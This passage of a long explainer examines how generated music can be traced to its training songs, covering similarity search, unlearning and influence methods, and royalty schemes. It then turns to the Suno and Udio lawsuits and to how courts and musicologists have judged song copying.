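A three-minute piece yields 171 such clips, so comparing the track with one song of that length takes 29,241 comparisons. The usual measure for two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

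$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a^{\top}b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The result supports only one of the four claims, resemblance. The calculation doesn't involve the generator, so it would list the 2015 song even for a similar track that a band recorded in 1995.

Search results also depend on which aspects of music the encoder represents, as Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026) point out in *ARIA*, a study of attribution methods for music. CLAP, a popular encoder, was trained to match recordings with text descriptions, so it may capture instruments and mood better than the notes of a melody. CLEWS was trained to recognize different versions of the same piece, which is closer to what the songwriter cares about.

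*Exploring Musical Roots* (Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo, 2024) used CLAP and another encoder to find the training clips most similar to generated music. The study set a threshold for near-copies by comparing music across more than five million song clips. Listeners largely agreed with the encoders' similarity rankings, which is good evidence that the search finds clips that resemble the generated music.

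Northwestern University's *Centering Sound Artists in Generative Music* (2024) aimed for an interface that warns users in real time when a generated track closely resembles a training clip. AI-tribution is a tool of this kind. Its 2026 user study measured 26 participants' reactions to the list of similar songs. Some of the results shown to them were staged, so the study did not test whether the tool lists the right songs.

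A harder test requires outputs with a known source. In *TrueMuse*, Yu and Liu (2026) made 648 fine-tuned versions of three open music generators, each trained on one to six clips that shared a melody, instrument, musician or genre. For 150 of the models, the source was a single clip with a distinctive melody. They then asked for new arrangements, such as one for string quartet or rock band, and checked whether embeddings from four encoders could match the results to the right clips. None of the encoders did so reliably, even with an extra layer trained for the task.

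Some of these failures may have come from the music models rather than the encoders. Yu and Liu knew which clips each model had trained on, but a model asked for a rock arrangement may not have reproduced the melody, so the encoders would have had no melody to detect. However, the test was easy in another respect, because a few clips dominated each model's last stage of training, and a song among millions would usually leave a weaker trace.

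A similarity score also needs a baseline. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two generators that take a reference recording as a prompt. On one set of songs, ACE-Step's output had an average style similarity of 0.65 to its own prompt, against 0.58 for the researchers' system, MixAudio. But ACE-Step's output scored 0.26 against prompts from unrelated songs, while MixAudio's scored 0.12. ACE-Step scored higher on its own prompts because its outputs are slightly more similar to songs in general. An expert who reports a similarity of 0.65 between the track and the 2015 song would therefore also have to report how the track scores against songs that nobody suspects it drew from.

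### How often generators produce near-copies

Kim and colleagues also searched MixAudio's output for copies of its training data. Most of them work for Neutune, the South Korean company that developed the system. MixAudio generates stems, which are single parts such as drums or bass, and logs the recordings it used as prompts. The researchers used four encoders, including musicDNA, their own version-recognition model, to search the training data for matches to 994 stems. Listeners then judged the closest matches.

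musicDNA flagged 59 stems. Only one was a substantial copy of a recording or composition whose owners the input record didn't name. Another 28 reproduced training material from owners whom the record did name, and nearly all the rest were unrelated to the supposed match. CLAP did much worse at this task. It flagged 56 stems, and listeners found 55 of them unrelated to the training music.

Kim and colleagues therefore found about one unrecorded copy per thousand stems, but listeners heard only the flagged stems, so the true rate could be higher. The result may not carry over to full songs with vocals, which MixAudio doesn't generate, or to a generator that takes text prompts. AI-tribution also found near-copies too rare for an experiment to rely on. Someone who deliberately asks for a famous song may get a near-copy far more often.

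### Unlearning the generated track

Sony AI, a research division of Sony Group, developed the best-known method for estimating influence in a large music generator. Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, trained a diffusion model on 115,000 tracks, about 4,356 hours of music. To trace a generated track, they:

1. copy the finished model and change its parameters so that it predicts the track worse, while disturbing the rest of what it learned as little as possible;
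2. compute the loss of both the original and the changed model on every training song;
3. score each song by how much its loss rose.

Unlearning the training songs instead, to see how each one affects the track, would take 115,000 rounds of unlearning. The reverse takes one. The new parameters are

$$\theta'=\theta+\frac{1}{n}F^{-1}\,\nabla L(\text{track},\theta)$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which takes the place of the Hessian in measuring curvature. Choi and colleagues keep only its diagonal, so each parameter gets its own step size but the calculation ignores how parameters interact. If the change is small, a song's loss rises by about

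$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(\text{song},\theta)^{\top}F^{-1}\,\nabla L(\text{track},\theta)$$

This is the influence formula with $F$ in place of $H$. The method therefore estimates dependence, but it approximates the curvature less accurately than K-FAC does, and the same doubts remain about whether its estimates match the results of retraining.

Choi and colleagues tested the method by unlearning each of 40 training tracks and checking where it ranked among all 115,000. With the best settings, every unlearned track ranked first, and the general quality of the model's output stayed the same. This is a useful check that the unlearning works, but it is easy to pass because the procedure is designed to raise the loss on the track being unlearned.

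Even so, the method failed badly when the unlearning included the silence that the model adds to extend short tracks to two minutes. The target's average rank was then about 6,600. When the researchers excluded silence from both unlearning and scoring, the targets ranked first, but some very short tracks kept appearing in the results for unrelated targets. They finally excluded silence from the unlearning but kept it in the scoring.

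The researchers also checked whether the highest-ranked songs sounded like the target. With the chosen settings, the top 100 had an average CLAP similarity to the target of 0.66, compared with 0.26 for the bottom 100. But a plain CLAP search would by definition do better on this test, so the result can't show that unlearning measures anything beyond resemblance.

For 16 newly generated tracks, the unlearning scores correlated at 0.46 with CLAP's scores and 0.32 with CLEWS's. Nobody retrained the generator, so the comparison doesn't show which scores were closest to the leave-one-out effect. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Group’s blueprint for AI music detection tech is promising* nevertheless reports that unlearning can trace the songs behind an output "even when nothing sounds alike".

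A later Sony AI study of image generators comes closest to a retraining check. For each of 20 generated images, Serrà and colleagues removed the 2% of training images that an attribution method ranked highest, up to 40% of the data in total. They then retrained the model and generated the images again from the same random noise. If the method had found the right sources, the new images should differ more from the originals than images generated after random removals.

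The table gives the AUC for telling the two kinds of removal apart by how much the images changed.

| Training images | Unlearning method that Choi and colleagues adapted | Serrà and colleagues' new version |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 0.548 | 0.897 |
| Paintings | 0.510 | 0.843 |
| Captioned photographs | 0.531 | 0.757 |

The older method was barely better than chance, which is a reason to doubt the music scores until someone checks them by retraining. It might work better on music, though, and Serrà and colleagues tuned its settings on only one of the three datasets. The new version adds several refinements, and the most important is that it measures the loss with the same random noise before and after unlearning. Its results are good evidence that it finds influential groups of images on average, though not that it is right about any one image.

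### Songs that score high for every track

Han and colleagues used retraining to check attribution in music. They fine-tuned two sizes each of MusicGen and InspireMusic on 30,000 ten-second segments from 10,000 tracks and generated 480 outputs per model. Then they removed the 3,000 segments that two gradient-based methods ranked highest for a particular prompt and repeated the fine-tuning.

In all four models and with both methods, the outputs for that prompt became less probable relative to outputs for other prompts. The difference was 0.003 to 0.023 in log-probability per token, after allowing for the effect of removing random segments. This shows that the scores are right on average for groups that make up a tenth of the fine-tuning data.

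The same experiment exposed a problem for royalties. Part of each segment's score was the same for every output, whatever it sounded like, and another part was shared by groups of outputs. The table gives each part's share of the total variation in scores, as a range across the four models.

| Method | Shared by all outputs | Shared within a group |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 11–40% | 11–21% |
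| TracIn | 14–65% | 13–24% |
| LoGra, an influence function with compressed gradients | 6–13% | 7–10% |
| TRAK | 2–4% | 3–5% |
| Expected by chance | 0.2% | 2% |

Earlier researchers attributed such shared scores to segments with unusually large gradients. Han and colleagues found that the scores had little relation to gradient size in most cases, and scaling all gradients to the same length left the shares almost unchanged. The high-scoring segments had gradients that pointed in a direction common to all the outputs. These segments may help the model produce music in general, which would explain why removing those with the highest shared scores made all outputs less probable.

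A scheme that uses the raw scores would pay the owners of these segments a little for every track. That could be a fair payment for helping to build the generator, but it wouldn't reward influence on a particular track. Han and colleagues propose separating the parts, so that a contract can specify which one it rewards. The groups wouldn't correspond to familiar genres, however. Two outputs in the same group shared a genre 9 to 20% of the time, compared with 8% by chance.

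Low overlap between the scores for different outputs doesn't make a method accurate, because random scores would have almost no overlap. In the *ARIA* study, TRAK had the least overlap between outputs and the best linear datamodeling score on a piano model, but that score was only 0.318. The other three methods scored between 0.089 and 0.149. On a larger audio model, some methods returned nearly the same songs for every track.

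### Dividing money by attribution score

*What does an attribution engine actually do?*, by the music publisher Corton, describes an engine that traces a generated track to the compositions, recordings and styles that shaped it and gives each song a relative weight. The weights then determine the payments. SOCAN's partnership with Musical AI has this aim, and Deng and colleagues propose a similar system modeled on Content ID, YouTube's tool for finding copyrighted material in uploaded videos.

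The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that Sony's technology could quantify contributions such as 30% from the Beatles and 10% from Queen. Complete Music Update, a music business newsletter, objected in February 2026 that the published method scores individual tracks and doesn't produce percentages for artists. Computing the losses for one generated track took about five hours on eight high-end processors, at a cost the newsletter estimated at roughly $250. A generator that makes thousands of tracks a day would need a far cheaper method.

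Sony's published evidence on accuracy consists of the 40 unlearned tracks and the comparison on 16 outputs. Kim and colleagues write that influence estimates are "not yet reliable enough" to base royalties on. Their company sells an alternative, but their claim is consistent with the retraining results.

The alternative is to pay for the recordings that users supply as prompts. MixAudio records these inputs, and Kim and colleagues tested their effect by swapping one and generating again, so they didn't need to estimate it. After a swap, the output's similarity in timbre to the new prompt rose from 0.63 to 0.89, while its similarity to the old one fell from 0.92 to 0.64. But this method covers only dependence on the prompt, so a songwriter whose song was in the training data would get no payment unless someone also used it as a prompt.

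Other critics object to the principle of paying artists by attribution. McBrearty (2026), in *AI Music Attribution Is Not Copyright Clearance*, calls it "nonsensical" from a copyright standpoint, but adds that this may not matter. A license can reward influence that copyright law doesn't protect, if both sides agree to it.

Royalty systems have always tolerated some error. Venable (2026), a US law firm, points out that music markets already use samples, proxies, reporting thresholds and negotiated rules. Errors in individual payments matter less when they cancel out over many tracks. Suppose a song deserves one cent from each generated track, and the attribution method is typically wrong by five cents in either direction:

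| Tracks | Correct payment | Typical error in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| 25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| 10,000 | $100 | $5 |

The last payment is accurate enough for most purposes, even though the score for any one track is nearly useless. A court deciding whether one track copied one song faces the situation in the first row, and a later error in the opposite direction would not correct a wrong verdict.

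Only independent errors cancel out. If the method also gives the song 0.2 cents too much every time, the overpayment reaches $20 after 10,000 tracks and keeps growing. The shared scores that Han and colleagues found could cause such errors. Attribution decay would make this worse, because the correct payments would shrink while the errors might not. Zhang (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, concludes that noisy attribution pushes payment toward fixed fees, which don't depend on the scores. A songwriter with a rarely used song might prefer a fixed fee, since the errors in a small number of payments have less chance to cancel out.

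### The lawsuits against Suno and Udio

The German case against Suno relied on close copies of well-known hits. *KI-Urteil* (2026), from the German music site laut.de, lists six songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin" and "Big in Japan". Suno denied copying the songs directly but admitted using one of them, "Forever Young", during development.

The Munich court's ruling of July 31, 2026 forbids Suno from reproducing the songs or training on them without permission. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that the ban also covers outputs that closely imitate the songs. Suno must also disclose related profits, but the ruling isn't final and damages aren't fully settled. GEMA's earlier victory over OpenAI is under appeal.

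Much of the judgment concerns how Suno got the music. The Freelance reports that the court found Suno had no lawful access to the songs because it had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions. The court also ruled on training in the United States and spent 30 pages on the American fair use doctrine. It heard research on extracting training data from models, which supports the claim of reproduction. Because the outputs were so close to the originals, GEMA did not need to estimate how much each song had influenced them.

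The American cases are at an earlier stage. Universal and Sony have two suits against Suno, which answered the second in October 2026. Schlinger (2026) reports in *Music Frontiers* that Sony's claims against Udio covered more than 61,000 recordings in spring 2026 and that a further case has added more than 30,000. Sony and Udio are still exchanging evidence, including the sample of prompt logs due on December 18.

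The labels' fingerprint matches support the claim that their recordings were in Suno's training data, but they don't show whether any generated track resembles those recordings. The Udio logs could show resemblance because they contain generated tracks, but someone would still have to decide which similarities come from copying.

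## How courts decide whether one song was copied from another

Courts have been making that decision about human composers for more than a century. Nobody can retrain a songwriter without the earlier song, so courts look at what the composer could have heard and at what the two songs share. Forensic musicologists supply most of the evidence about the music. Their usual procedure has five steps:

1. Transcribe both songs into notation.
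2. Align the passages that sound alike.
3. List what the passages share and where they differ.
4. Search earlier music for the shared features.
5. Judge whether copying or coincidence better explains whatever the search leaves over.

### Transcribing and aligning

The US District Court for the Central District of California described one expert's work in *Andy Stone, et al. v. Mariah Carey, et al* (2025). Stone, who performs as Vince Vance, released a song called "All I Want for Christmas Is You" in 1989, five years before Carey's hit of the same name. Carey's side hired Lawrence Ferrara, a musicologist at New York University. Ferrara moved both songs into C major, so that a difference in key wouldn't hide shared notes, and compared their structure, harmony, rhythm, melody and lyrics.

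In the first eight bars of the verses, the only chords that matched were the C chords in bars 1 and 4. Stone's song is a slow ballad at 72 beats a minute, while most of Carey's runs at 150. Ferrara also lined up the melodies the two singers use for the title and found that no corresponding notes had the same pitch or length.

Robert Fink, a musicologist on Stone's side, found four matching pitches in that same title phrase. But he had left out the rhythm, and later admitted that the rhythms differ. An expert who ignores rhythm can line up the notes in many more ways, so some matches will appear between almost any two tunes.

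For older songs, the experts also have to settle what counts as the song. In *Structured Asset Sales, LLC v. Sheeran* (2024), a company with a share of the royalties from Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On" (1973) sued Ed Sheeran over "Thinking Out Loud". The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that the 1973 copyright protects only the five pages of sheet music sent to the Copyright Office, not parts that appear only in Gaye's recording.

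The sheet music has no bass line. The company's expert, John Covach, inferred one from the lowest notes of the written chords, and it matched the bass in both recordings. The trial judge excluded this opinion, and the Second Circuit agreed. The judges reasoned that if any musician would play that bass line on seeing those chords, adding it doesn't make the combination more original. A song from 2015 falls under a later law that lets composers register a recording, so its owner doesn't have to rely on sheet music.

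### What a search of earlier songs changes

Suppose that a human songwriter, not a generator, wrote the track that resembles the 2015 song. An expert puts both choruses in the same key and numbers each note by its place in the scale, with 1 for the key note:

| Note | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 chorus | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
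| Later chorus | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The first seven notes match, and they also have the same rhythm. The weight of that match depends on how often songs share such a pattern without any copying. Say the expert searches 10,000 earlier songs and treats the share that contain the pattern as the chance of a coincidence. If someone copying the chorus would be certain to reproduce the pattern, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by that share. With invented counts:

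| Shared feature | Earlier songs that contain it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| First four notes | 2,000 | 5 |
| All seven notes, in any rhythm | 100 | 100 |
| All seven notes in the same rhythm | 2 | 5,000 |

The opening is a stock figure, so sharing it means little. The longer pattern with its rhythm looks like strong evidence of copying.

But suppose one of those two earlier songs is a folk tune that the later songwriter may have known. If there is a 10% chance that the later songwriter would have used the tune without ever hearing the 2015 song, the likelihood ratio becomes

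$$\frac{1}{0.1+0.9\times 0.0002}\approx 10$$

A single earlier song has reduced the ratio from 5,000 to 10, although the pattern is still just as rare. If the 2015 songwriter also took the melody from the folk tune, it wasn't original to the 2015 song.

The ratio also assumes that the expert chose the pattern before searching. If the expert keeps adding details to the pattern, any two songs will share some combination that appears nowhere else. Coincidental matches are also more likely to turn up for a hit, because many songwriters may compare their own work with it. Out of 5,000 unrelated choruses, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of matching the hit this closely, about one will match it by coincidence.

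Experts in court seldom give counts like these, but researchers have automated part of the search. Yuan, Cronin and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases*, describe a 2009 program that compares two melodies and weights the features they share by how common those features are in a set of 14,063 pop songs.

Lawyers call the earlier music prior art, a term borrowed from patent law. It can show that a feature is common property, which copyright doesn't protect, or point to a source that both composers used. In the Sheeran case, the company claimed a combination of a four-chord progression and a rhythm in which some chords arrive slightly ahead of the beat. Ferrara, who was also Sheeran's expert, found the same combination in at least two earlier songs, "Georgy Girl" and "Since I Lost My Baby".

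Covach replied that the combination wasn't in the most popular recordings of those songs. The Second Circuit considered this irrelevant, because Sheeran was using the songs to show that the combination was commonplace. If Sheeran had argued that both composers took the combination from "Georgy Girl", it would have mattered whether they could have heard a version that included it.

Another musicologist on the company's side, Walter Everett, had searched more than 6,000 songs from 1955 to 1975 and found the features Everett considered most distinctive in "Let's Get It On" in only a few of them. Such a result can help both sides, because a rare feature is less likely to be shared by coincidence, but even a few earlier uses show that the song's owner wasn't the first to think of it.

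An expert doesn't always have to search earlier songs for both lyrics and melodies. In the Carey case, Ferrara checked the lyrics of 38 earlier Christmas songs and found the idea behind the title in at least 19. He didn't do a comparable search for earlier melodies because he had found no musical similarity that needed explaining.

### Whether the defendant copied

A plaintiff in the United States has to prove that the defendant copied the earlier song and took enough protected expression for the copying to be illegal. Few plaintiffs have direct evidence of copying, such as an admission. Most rely on evidence that the defendant had access to the earlier song, together with probative similarity, meaning similarities that make copying more likely than coincidence or a shared source.

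A small oddity can be stronger evidence of copying than a long passage of ordinary music. In a case about mannequins, a mistake in making the plaintiff's mannequin gave it two hairlines, and the defendant's had two as well. Two sculptors copying human faces would be very unlikely to both add a second hairline.

*Arnstein v. Porter*, decided by the Second Circuit in 1946, is the main source of this division between copying and taking too much. Ira Arnstein accused Cole Porter of stealing several songs and claimed that Porter's "stooges" had followed him. The judges found parts of this story fantastic but sent the case to a jury. They held that experts could analyze the music to help show whether Porter copied, but that ordinary listeners should decide whether he took too much, because they are the audience for popular songs. The jury found for Porter.

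A composer can infringe a song's copyright without remembering the song. In *Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs* (1976), the owner of the Chiffons' hit "He's So Fine" sued George Harrison over "My Sweet Lord". Both songs repeat a short phrase, 5–3–2, four times, and then repeat another, 5–6–1–6–1. Both add the same grace note in the same place. Judge Richard Owen accepted that neither phrase was new but found the pattern of repetitions highly unusual.

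Owen believed that Harrison had not copied on purpose. But "He's So Fine" had been a hit in both the United States and Britain, so Harrison had access to it, and Owen concluded that he had copied it subconsciously. The ruling makes independent creation harder to prove, because a composer's honest denial is no longer enough. It also lets a court find copying when nobody, including the composer, knows how the earlier song influenced the later one.

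*Selle v. Gibb* involved the reverse situation, in which the songs were very similar but access was doubtful. Ronald Selle, a part-time musician, sued the Bee Gees over "How Deep Is Your Love". He had performed his own song a few times around Chicago and mailed it to some publishers. The opening eight bars had 34 notes in Selle's song and 40 in the Bee Gees', and 24 of them matched in pitch and position. Selle's expert testified that the two songs could not have been written independently, and the Bee Gees called no expert in reply. The jury found for Selle.

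The trial judge overturned the verdict, and a federal appeals court in Chicago agreed in 1984. Some courts accept a very strong likeness, called striking similarity, in place of proof of access. But the appeals court wanted at least some evidence that the Bee Gees could have heard the song, and there was almost none. The group also had a work tape from the session where they wrote their own song. Yuan and colleagues note that if two composers write the same melody independently, each gets a copyright in it.

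Access is easier to argue now that almost any song could be online, but plaintiffs still need a plausible account of how the defendant came across the song. In *Ambrosetti v. Oregon Catholic Press* (2025), a dispute over two religious songs, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, left two possibilities for a trial. The defendant's composer might have received the earlier song through a chain of people who had it, or might have come across it because it was widely known. The publisher's letters acknowledging receipt of the song would have helped the plaintiff, but the trial court excluded them because the plaintiff disclosed them too late, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Ambrosetti v. Oregon Catholic Press*.

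For years, the Ninth Circuit also let a plaintiff with strong proof of access win with less similarity. It ended this "inverse ratio rule" in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), writing that access "in no way can prove substantial similarity" (as quoted by the district court in the Carey case). The owner of "Taurus", an instrumental by the band Spirit, had sued over the opening of "Stairway to Heaven". The jury found that Led Zeppelin had access to "Taurus" but that the songs weren't substantially similar, and the Ninth Circuit let the verdict stand.

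Access can still help show that copying happened. But on this reasoning, a songwriter suing over the generated track must show just as much similarity even after proving that the generator trained on the 2015 song.

### How much similarity is enough

Substantial similarity concerns only protected expression. A shared rhythm might help show that a composer copied, but the composer can still win if copyright doesn't protect that rhythm. Courts don't always use separate names for the two kinds of similarity. In the Sheeran case, the Second Circuit called both "substantial similarity".

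The Ninth Circuit applies an extrinsic test and an intrinsic test. In the extrinsic test, the plaintiff lists the similarities between the songs, and the court discards those in unprotected material and decides how much protection the rest deserves. Music plaintiffs must present an expert for this test. The intrinsic test asks whether an ordinary listener would find the songs substantially similar, and the jury answers it without expert help. A plaintiff must pass both tests, but a judge can decide the extrinsic test before trial, so a weak expert report can end the case.

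The Second Circuit asks what an ordinary listener would notice, and pays more attention to protected elements when a song mixes them with unprotected ones. Musicologize's *Music Copyright in the 9th Circuit and the 2nd Circuit*, a guide from a practicing expert's firm, says experts play a smaller role there because judges may trust their own comparison of the works. But an expert can determine the outcome by showing which elements are commonplace, as Ferrara did for Sheeran.

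| Question | What an expert may do in the Second Circuit | What an expert may do in the Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Did the defendant copy? | Take the music apart and explain the similarities | The same |
| Which shared elements does copyright protect? | Present earlier music; the judge may decide before trial | Compare the songs and present earlier music for the extrinsic test |
| Would ordinary listeners find the songs too similar? | At most help the court understand the comparison | Nothing; the jury applies the intrinsic test alone |

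*Williams v. Gaye* shows how much can depend on opposing experts and on what the jury hears. Marvin Gaye's family claimed that Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams had copied "Got to Give It Up" in "Blurred Lines". Thicke and Williams admitted having Gaye's music in mind. One of the family's musicologists described a "constellation" of eight similarities, while the musicologist for Thicke and Williams found no substantial similarity in melody, harmony or rhythm.

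The two sides also fought over whether jurors should hear Gaye's full recording or only versions based on the sheet music. The trial judge kept the full recording out, but the jury still found for the family. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit upheld most of the verdict by two votes to one, partly because the defendants had not asked for judgment as a matter of law during the trial. The dissenting judge thought the songs differed in melody, harmony and rhythm, and that the family had won protection for a style.

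The dispute over recordings matters because listeners respond to more than protected expression. According to Musicologize, instruments, key and tempo often sway them, even though the law largely excludes these from the comparison.

In *Gray v. Hudson*, the Christian rapper Marcus Gray, known as Flame, sued Katy Perry over a repeated eight-note figure in "Dark Horse". In scale steps, Perry's figure goes 3–3–3–3–2–2–1–5, and one version of the figure in Gray's "Joyful Noise" goes 3–3–3–3–2–2–2–1. A jury found infringement and awarded $2.8 million in 2019, but the trial judge threw out the verdict the next year. The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in 2022, agreeing that the shared elements were common building blocks. "Jolly Old Saint Nicholas" opens with the same eight scale steps as that version of Gray's figure, though in a major key.

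The judges accepted that a combination of common elements can deserve protection if it is original enough, but they didn't find one here. The Second Circuit reached the same result for Sheeran's chords and rhythm, and added that the two songs as a whole had different melodies and lyrics. Even the chords differed slightly, since Gaye's song moves from the first chord of the key to the third, fourth and fifth, while Sheeran's stays on the first chord before moving to the fourth and fifth. The Second Circuit declined to set a minimum number of elements for a protected combination, because the number of elements alone doesn't determine originality.

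English courts ask similar questions, but a single judge usually answers them all and publishes the reasons. In *Sheeran v. Chokri* (2022), the High Court compared a hook in Sheeran's "Shape of You" with one in Sami Chokri's "Oh Why". Both rise through the first four notes of a minor pentatonic scale, a five-note scale common in pop. Musicologists testified for both sides. The judge, Antony Zacaroli, found that the phrase was so short and obvious that Sheeran had no need to take it from another song, and that the claim he had heard "Oh Why" was only speculative. Zacaroli therefore concluded that Sheeran had not copied the hook, either deliberately or subconsciously. An American jury could have reached the same verdict without explaining which of these points decided it.

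### Recent cases that turned on expert reports

Stone's case against Carey failed in March 2025 because of the reports by Stone's own experts. Neither expert had searched earlier music. Fink's report was preliminary and about two pages long. Matthew Sakakeeny of Tulane University estimated that Carey had copied or modified half of the lyrics, but he counted "silver bells" and "sleigh rides" in one song as a match for "sleigh bells" in the other.

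The judge excluded both reports because experts who don't remove commonplace material can't help with the extrinsic test. Stone then had nothing to contradict Ferrara and lost without a trial. A suit against the singer Karol G and the DJ Tiësto failed partly for the same reason, according to Pryor Cashman, the law firm that defended the suit. The plaintiff's expert had not reviewed relevant earlier music either.

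A New York court was more lenient about the expert reports in a case against Dua Lipa, though the plaintiffs still lost. As Loeb & Loeb's *Larball Publishing Company, Inc. v. Dua Lipa* (2025) explains, the owners of two older songs claimed that "Levitating" copied them. Lipa's side asked the judge to exclude the plaintiffs' musicologists for not filtering out commonplace elements. The judge refused because whoever decides the case must do that filtering, not the expert, but struck the experts' statements that the similarities proved infringement. The judge ruled that the remaining similarity, a descending scale plus one more shared note, wasn't enough.

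A plaintiff with a similar theory did better in April 2025, when the Ninth Circuit revived a suit against Sam Smith and Normani over "Dancing With a Stranger". The owner of the 2015 song "Dancing With Strangers" had brought the suit, and a California judge had dismissed it after hearing from the experts. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Sound and Color, LLC v. Samuel Smith* (2025), the appeals judges held that the 2015 song's hook might be a protected combination of unprotected elements, and that a reasonable jury could find a similar combination in Smith's song. Law360's *Sam Smith Struggles To End 'Dancing With A Stranger' IP Suit* reports that the trial judge has since called another dismissal unlikely. The ruling doesn't bind later courts, and future experts can learn little from it about how many shared elements they need.

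The largest of these cases concerns the drum pattern behind much of reggaeton. The Jamaican producer Cleveland Browne and the estate of his partner, Wycliffe Johnson, claim that Drake, Bad Bunny and many others copied the pattern from their 1989 track "Fish Market". Pryor Cashman, which represents many of the defendants, says the case involves more than 160 artists and companies and nearly 2,000 songs.

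Loeb & Loeb's *Browne v. Donalds* (2026) reports that the judge, André Birotte, left the dispute for a jury in July 2026. The two sides' experts disagreed about which elements the tracks contained, how those elements worked together and whether they were commonplace, and Birotte considered both accounts credible. He also barred Browne from giving an expert opinion on the pattern's originality. Browne could describe how they made the track, but that knowledge doesn't show what earlier musicians had done.

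Two months later, in *Cleveland Constantine Browne et al v. Rodney Sebastian Clark et al* (2026), Birotte reversed part of this ruling. The plaintiffs had described the pattern with a two-bar transcription but pointed to "Fish Market" and two related tracks together as its source. They did not say clearly that the whole pattern was in "Fish Market" until a hearing in August. Birotte held that a protected combination has to exist in one identified work. Assembling one from several works, or rearranging parts of a single work, is "an attempt to create the asserted copyrighted work through the litigation itself".

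The court rejected the theory that the plaintiffs own this combination, but did not decide whether the rhythm is original. The decision also limits the problem in the worked example, where an expert can make any match look rare by choosing the details afterwards. An expert can still pick features that favor one side, but those features must occur together in a real piece of music.

In *Baby step in the right direction for the Reggaeton Case*, McBrearty (2026) wants a matching rule for the other side of the comparison. McBrearty, a forensic musicologist and the founder of Musicologize, has asked since 2023 for the single clearest example of "Fish Market" in another record, and says nobody has offered one.

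## How reliable musical similarity judgments have been

Nearly all of these cases depended on someone's judgment of how similar two songs were. Researchers have mostly tested how good such judgments are by presenting the disputed songs to volunteers or computer programs and comparing the answers with the courts' rulings.

### Listeners who heard the disputed songs

Yuan and colleagues selected 40 music copyright cases from an online collection of 301, keeping those with a known outcome and full recordings of both works. The cases date from 1915 to 2018 and come from seven jurisdictions, though 30 are American. Of the 51 participants, 28 heard the disputed passages in the original recordings. The other 23 judged them from the melody alone or the written lyrics alone. A computer piano played the melodies of both songs in the same key and at the same speed. The participants read instructions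 based on those American juries receive, rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 5, and said whether the second song infringed the first.

On average, participants agreed with the court in 57.9% of cases when they heard the recordings, 57.5% when they heard the melodies and 51.5% when they read the lyrics. The courts found no infringement in 22 of the 40 cases, so someone who always answered "no" would have agreed with the court in 55% of them.

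Yuan and colleagues also report a maximum agreement of 83% for listeners, but they calculated it differently. They averaged the 28 listeners' similarity ratings for each pair, then used the cut-off that best separated the infringing pairs from the others. Averaging removes much of the variation between listeners, and the cut-off corrects for their tendency to answer "no". But the cut-off was chosen to fit these same 40 cases, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

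The AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, was above 0.7 for recordings and melodies but no better than chance for lyrics. Similarity ratings of recordings and melodies can therefore help predict how a court will rule, but those predictions can often be wrong.

People who described themselves as musicians did about as well as the others, but there were only 11 of them. Nearly all the participants were native Chinese speakers, and most of the songs were in English, so the results may not carry over to an American jury.

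### Programs that compare melodies

The simplest program in these studies calculates percent melodic identity, or PMI. Savage, Cronin and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Music Copyright Infringement*, adapted it from a method for comparing DNA and protein sequences. The program puts both melodies in the same key, ignores rhythm, aligns the notes and counts the matches. With $L_1$ and $L_2$ for the number of notes in each melody,

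$$\text{PMI}=100\times\frac{\text{identical notes}}{(L_1+L_2)/2}$$

The two invented choruses in the previous section share seven of their eight notes, which gives a PMI of 87.5%. The best cut-off for Yuan and colleagues' 40 cases was 44.6%, so the program would classify the later chorus as infringing. It would do so even if both songwriters had taken the melody from a folk tune, because the calculation compares only the two melodies. The figures in "Dark Horse" and "Joyful Noise" have the same note in six of eight positions, or 75%, yet the Ninth Circuit found that they shared only common building blocks.

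Pendzich and Müllensiefen (2009) built the program from the previous section that does take other music into account. It cuts each melody into short motifs, such as two successive intervals, and gives each motif the weight

$$w(\text{motif})=\log\frac{\text{songs in the collection}}{\text{songs that contain the motif}}$$

A motif that occurs in every song has a weight of zero. One version of the program adds up the weights of the motifs the two songs share and divides the sum by the total weight of the motifs in the plaintiff's song.

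Pendzich and Müllensiefen illustrate the weights with the opening of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", which has nine different two-interval motifs. The two that contain the upward leap between the first "twinkle" and the second are rare and have weights of 1.57 and 1.36. The other seven are common, and their weights total only 2.33. A later song with just the two rare motifs would therefore score 56%, and one with just the seven common ones would score 44%. Like PMI, the 2009 program ignored rhythm.

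The table shows how often the programs agreed with the courts. It includes a pilot study, *Perceptual vs. Automated Judgements of Music Copyright Infringement* (Yuan, Oishi and colleagues, 2020), in which 20 listeners agreed with the courts 49 to 58% of the time.

| Study | Cases | Score for always giving the more common ruling | Best agreement for a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendzich and Müllensiefen | 20, all about melody | 65% | 90% (18 cases) |
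| Savage and colleagues | The same 20 | 65% | 80% (16 cases) |
| Yuan and colleagues, pilot | 17, all about melody | 53% | 71% (12 cases) |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2023 | 40, about melody, lyrics, rhythm or sound | 55% | 75% (30 cases) |

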